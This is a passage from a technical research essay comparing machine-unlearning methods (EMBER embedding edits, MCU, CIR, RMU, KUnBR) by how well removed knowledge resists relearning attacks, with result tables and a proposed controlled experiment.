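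| 4 | 25.9 | 45.6 | 25.9 |
| 8 | 44.9 | 30.4 | 31.6 |
| 16 | 24.7 | 50.0 | 15.2 |
| 32 | 23.4 | 50.0 | 29.1 |

The averages for the three columns are 30%, 44% and 25%, so there is no steady trend. The results also look noisy. With 32 blocks and three quarters edited, the model scored 53.8% after unlearning and 29.1% after relearning, and it's hard to see why training on related facts would lower the score. Every version started with the same unlearning of the whole model, so the table can't show what happens when the other layers stay untouched.

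### Changing every stage of an image classifier

*Erase at the Core* (Lee, Kim and Kim, 2026) applies the unlearning loss at several depths of an image classifier. It extends contrastive unlearning, which moves the features of forgotten images towards those of retained images at a single layer. The extended method increases the average similarity between the two groups after each of the network's four stages, using small temporary modules attached after the first three. A second loss at every stage keeps the retained images easy to classify. The method gives later stages more weight because their features are more specific to particular classes.

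In a test that removed 100 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, both versions reduced accuracy on the removed classes to zero, but the one-layer version left much more information about those classes in the hidden layers. On a scale where the original network scores 1 and a retrained network scores 0, the one-layer version scored 0.403 and the four-stage version scored 0.051. Test accuracy on the retained classes was 76.5% for the original network, 75.5% for the one-layer version and 73.8% for the four-stage version.

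Lee and colleagues also count lower similarity to the original network's features as a success. The similarity was 38.7 out of 100 after the wider edit and 69.5 after the one-layer edit, but 86.2 for a network retrained without the classes. By this measure, the wider edit changed the features much more than removing the classes required. Neither score measures relearning, and some of the changes might be easy to reverse.

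### Editing the token embeddings

All the language-model methods described so far change weights inside the layers. Suslik and colleagues argue that these methods miss the knowledge in the token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, one for each token in the vocabulary. The vector for "Hogwarts" may already contain a good deal about Harry Potter, and every layer can use it.

Their method, EMBER, looks for directions that the embeddings of related tokens share. It collects the tokens in 300 sentences about the concept and 300 ordinary sentences, and approximates their embeddings as a product of two matrices:

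$$E^{\top} \approx ZY$$

Each column $z_i$ of $Z$ is a direction, and $Y_{i,t}$ is the amount of it in token $t$. For each direction, the method keeps only the largest 1% of the amounts, so that each direction belongs to a small group of tokens. It selects directions that are at least twice as strong, on average, in tokens found only in the concept sentences as in tokens found only in the ordinary ones. A language model then checks that the tokens in each group really concern the concept. On average this leaves about two directions per concept in Gemma 2 2B and three in Llama 3.1 8B. EMBER subtracts them from the tokens that belong to the concept:

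$$e_t \leftarrow e_t - \delta \sum_{i \in \text{concept}} Y_{i,t}\, z_i$$

With $\delta = 1$, this removes exactly what the factorisation found. Forgetting improved as $\delta$ increased to around 50, so the best edits push the vectors far past zero in the concept's directions. EMBER edits at most 174 tokens in Llama's vocabulary, or about 0.14% of it.

Adding EMBER to existing methods made relearning much less effective. On Llama, it lowered accuracy after relearning from 70% to 47% for RMU and from 76% to 52% for CRISP. On Gemma, it lowered accuracy from 56% to 47% for RMU and from 55% to 42% for CRISP. The best combination paired EMBER with an MLP method that applies a similar factorisation to neuron activations. The MLP method finds the concept's directions at each layer, then removes them from both of the MLP's weight matrices across a chosen range of layers. With this combination, accuracy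 on Llama was 29% after unlearning and 35% after relearning.

Suslik and colleagues also repeated the experiment five times on five of the concepts. The table shows Llama's average results as percentages. "Related topics" are subjects close to the removed concept, such as other fantasy novels, that the removal should not affect.

| Parts edited | After unlearning | After relearning | Related topics | MMLU |
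| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embeddings only | 40.8 | 52.6 | 84.2 | 63.2 |
| MLPs only, by factorisation | 45.0 | 54.2 | 74.0 | 60.2 |
| MLPs by factorisation, and embeddings | 31.9 | 40.8 | 76.5 | 62.0 |
| RMU | 23.0 | 67.9 | 75.5 | 62.4 |
| RMU and embeddings | 22.7 | 44.8 | 76.3 | 62.1 |

The last two rows make the cleanest comparison. RMU did equally well with and without EMBER on everything measured before relearning, but the two versions differed by 23 points afterward. This is good evidence that editing another part of the model can make removal last. The first three rows also support this, since editing both parts worked better than editing either alone. But editing both also makes a larger change, and Suslik and colleagues didn't match the size of the edits.

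Adding EMBER usually helped the model keep its knowledge of related topics, probably because the MLP edit could then be gentler, but it made text about the concept's own vocabulary less reliable. After the removal of Valentine's Day, Llama could still describe the scent of a rose, but it repeated itself endlessly when asked for a romantic film. Adding EMBER to RMU or CRISP also left slightly more of the concept intact when questions had no answer options. With RMU on Llama, accuracy on these questions rose from 4.2% to 8.1%, compared with 67.1% for the original model.

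Both the direction of the edit and the tokens it changes matter. EMBER alone lowered Llama's accuracy on the 18 concepts to 45.8%. Adding random noise to the same tokens, with its strength tuned the same way, lowered accuracy only to 76.9%.

Embedding edits may last for a reason that has little to do with depth. Fine-tuning changes a token's input vector only when that token appears in the training text, at least in models like Llama that have separate input and output embeddings. The vector for a rare name therefore gets few updates, and after an edit with a large $\delta$, those updates would have to move it far to undo the edit. This is an extreme case of the point in *Distance Is Not Enough* that training can't undo a change to a weight whose input stays inactive.

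It is also unclear how much knowledge EMBER removes from the rest of the model. After the removal of Harry Potter, Gemma could still discuss Prince Harry, but responded to a question mentioning Harry Potter with a request for more context. The edit may have stopped the model from recognising the name while leaving facts about the books in its MLPs. Suslik and colleagues note that their edits cover only English tokens, so the concept could remain accessible in other languages. Asking about the books in another language, or describing them without any edited token, would help to show whether the facts are gone or just can't be reached through the edited tokens.

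### Aiming at directions that are hard to restore

Other work makes removal last longer by changing the direction of the updates. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* splits a model's activations into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. A few dominant components account for most of the variance, and many minor ones account for the rest. The paper found that unlearning mostly moves activations along the dominant components, and that relearning often reverses more than 90% of that movement. Changes along minor components were much harder to reverse.

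A simplified analysis suggests why. If activations vary along component $k$ with variance $\sigma_k^2$, then after $T$ steps of relearning the recovered share of the change is roughly

$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where $c$ is a constant. Suppose relearning has restored 95% of the change along one component. Along a component with a hundredth of the variance, it would have restored only 3%. The analysis treats the model as nearly linear and assumes that the relearning text has the same dominant components as the forgotten text.

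Minor component unlearning (MCU), the method that follows from this, removes the average direction and the dominant components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss. Collapse of irrelevant representations (CIR), which Sondej and Yang introduced in 2025, similarly removes the dominant components from each gradient before the weights change. Because all kinds of text share these components, updates along them tend to harm unrelated abilities, and training on almost anything can reverse those updates.

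The table gives results for both methods on the cybersecurity part of WMDP with Llama 3.1 8B, again measured with Deeb and Roger's test. MLP Breaking is a loss that pushes MLP outputs on forbidden text towards being orthogonal to their original values. All figures are percentages.

| Method | After unlearning | After relearning | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 57.6 | – | 65.1 |
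| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| RMU with MCU | 28.8 | 53.9 | 49.3 |
| RMU with CIR | 28.0 | 50.5 | 64.1 |
| RMU with CIR and MCU | 31.7 | 43.3 | 64.7 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 61.8 |
| MLP Breaking with MCU | 26.0 | 52.0 | 60.4 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 65.0 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.7 |

MCU barely helps by itself. CIR helps more, and it also prevents nearly all the damage to general knowledge. With both, MLP Breaking kept accuracy after relearning at 31.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and lowered the MMLU score by only 0.4 points. This weakens the idea that a durable edit must be large enough to harm the rest of the model.

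### Wider edits or better-aimed ones?

The experiments used different models and questions, so their raw scores aren't comparable. A fairer measure is the share of the accuracy lost in unlearning that relearning recovers. If unlearning lowers a score from 80% to 30% and relearning raises it to 70%, relearning has recovered 40 of the 50 lost points, or 80%. The table compares each method with and without an addition. The first two rows are for Llama 3.1 8B on all 18 concepts, the third is for Llama 3 8B on WMDP, and the last two are for Llama 3.1 8B on the cybersecurity part of WMDP.

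| Method | Addition | Recovered without it | Recovered with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RMU | Embedding edits | 77% | 40% |
| CRISP | Embedding edits | 82% | 44% |
| Gradient difference | Training each chosen block separately | 91% | 26% |
| RMU | CIR and MCU | 90% | 45% |
| MLP Breaking | CIR and MCU | 94% | 18% |

Editing more layers isn't enough to make removal last. Gradient difference trained every layer, yet relearning recovered 91% of what was lost. KUnBR's gain came from retraining some of the same layers in a different way, while CIR and MCU changed the direction of the updates. Only the embedding edits reached weights that the original method had not changed, and those edits were also large and carefully targeted.

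The evidence therefore suggests that what an edit targets matters more than how many layers it changes, but the number of layers could still matter once the edit is well targeted. The main evidence for this is the RMU comparison, where the two versions looked equally good until the relearning test. KUnBR also fits this idea, since its procedure forces a substantial change in every block it selects. An edit applied to 20 layers may affect the knowledge it is meant to remove in only two of them.

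### An experiment with only the number of layers varied

None of these studies isolates the effect of the number of layers edited. A researcher could test it by taking one model and one unlearning loss and editing nested sets of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 layers. All the versions would have to forget equally well at first, lose the same amount of general knowledge and knowledge of related topics, and have their weights moved by the same total distance. One run per version wouldn't meet all three conditions, so the researcher would need to run each version at many strengths and compare only the runs that match.

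Even with these controls, the usual measure of distance gives wide edits an advantage. If $n$ layers move equally and the total distance is $D$, each layer moves by $D/\sqrt{n}$, and their combined contribution can change by $\sqrt{n}\,D$. In the earlier example, layers 5 and 8 each write half of a feature, and layer 12 needs a strength of 0.8. If distance is measured by the change in what the layers write, an edit of 0.5 to layer 5 alone leaves a strength of 0.5. Changing both layers by 0.35 gives about the same total distance but leaves a strength of only 0.3. Relearning then has to restore 0.5 after the wide edit, compared with 0.3 after the single-layer edit. To see whether width has any further benefit, researchers should also compare edits that leave the feature equally strong.

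Experiments should also vary the number of layers edited while keeping the number of trained weights fixed. One version could train a million weights in a single layer, and another could spread a million weights over 16 layers. Both should use CIR or a similar method, because removed knowledge seems to return after a poorly targeted edit, however many layers the edit covers.

The relearning test should let the attacker train every weight, including the embeddings, and try several learning rates. Some runs should train on related facts and others on the forgotten material itself, because a method that hides each fact in a different layer could pass Deeb and Roger's test, which retrains only on related facts. Running the same test on a model trained on data filtered to exclude the material would show how quickly it can be learned for the first time.

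If several layers write the feature jointly, relearning should slow as the edit covers more of them, and editing layers beyond those should have no further effect. If only the total size of the change matters, spreading the same amount of change over more layers should not affect relearning speed. If the knowledge sits in a narrow band of layers, spreading that change beyond the band should make removal less durable.

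Even if the knowledge returns more slowly, the edited layers may still each be hiding it rather than removing it. The researcher could check for this without any training by putting each edited layer into the original model by itself, as in KUnBR. If one edited layer is enough to stop the original model from answering, that layer must be blocking knowledge that the other layers still hold.
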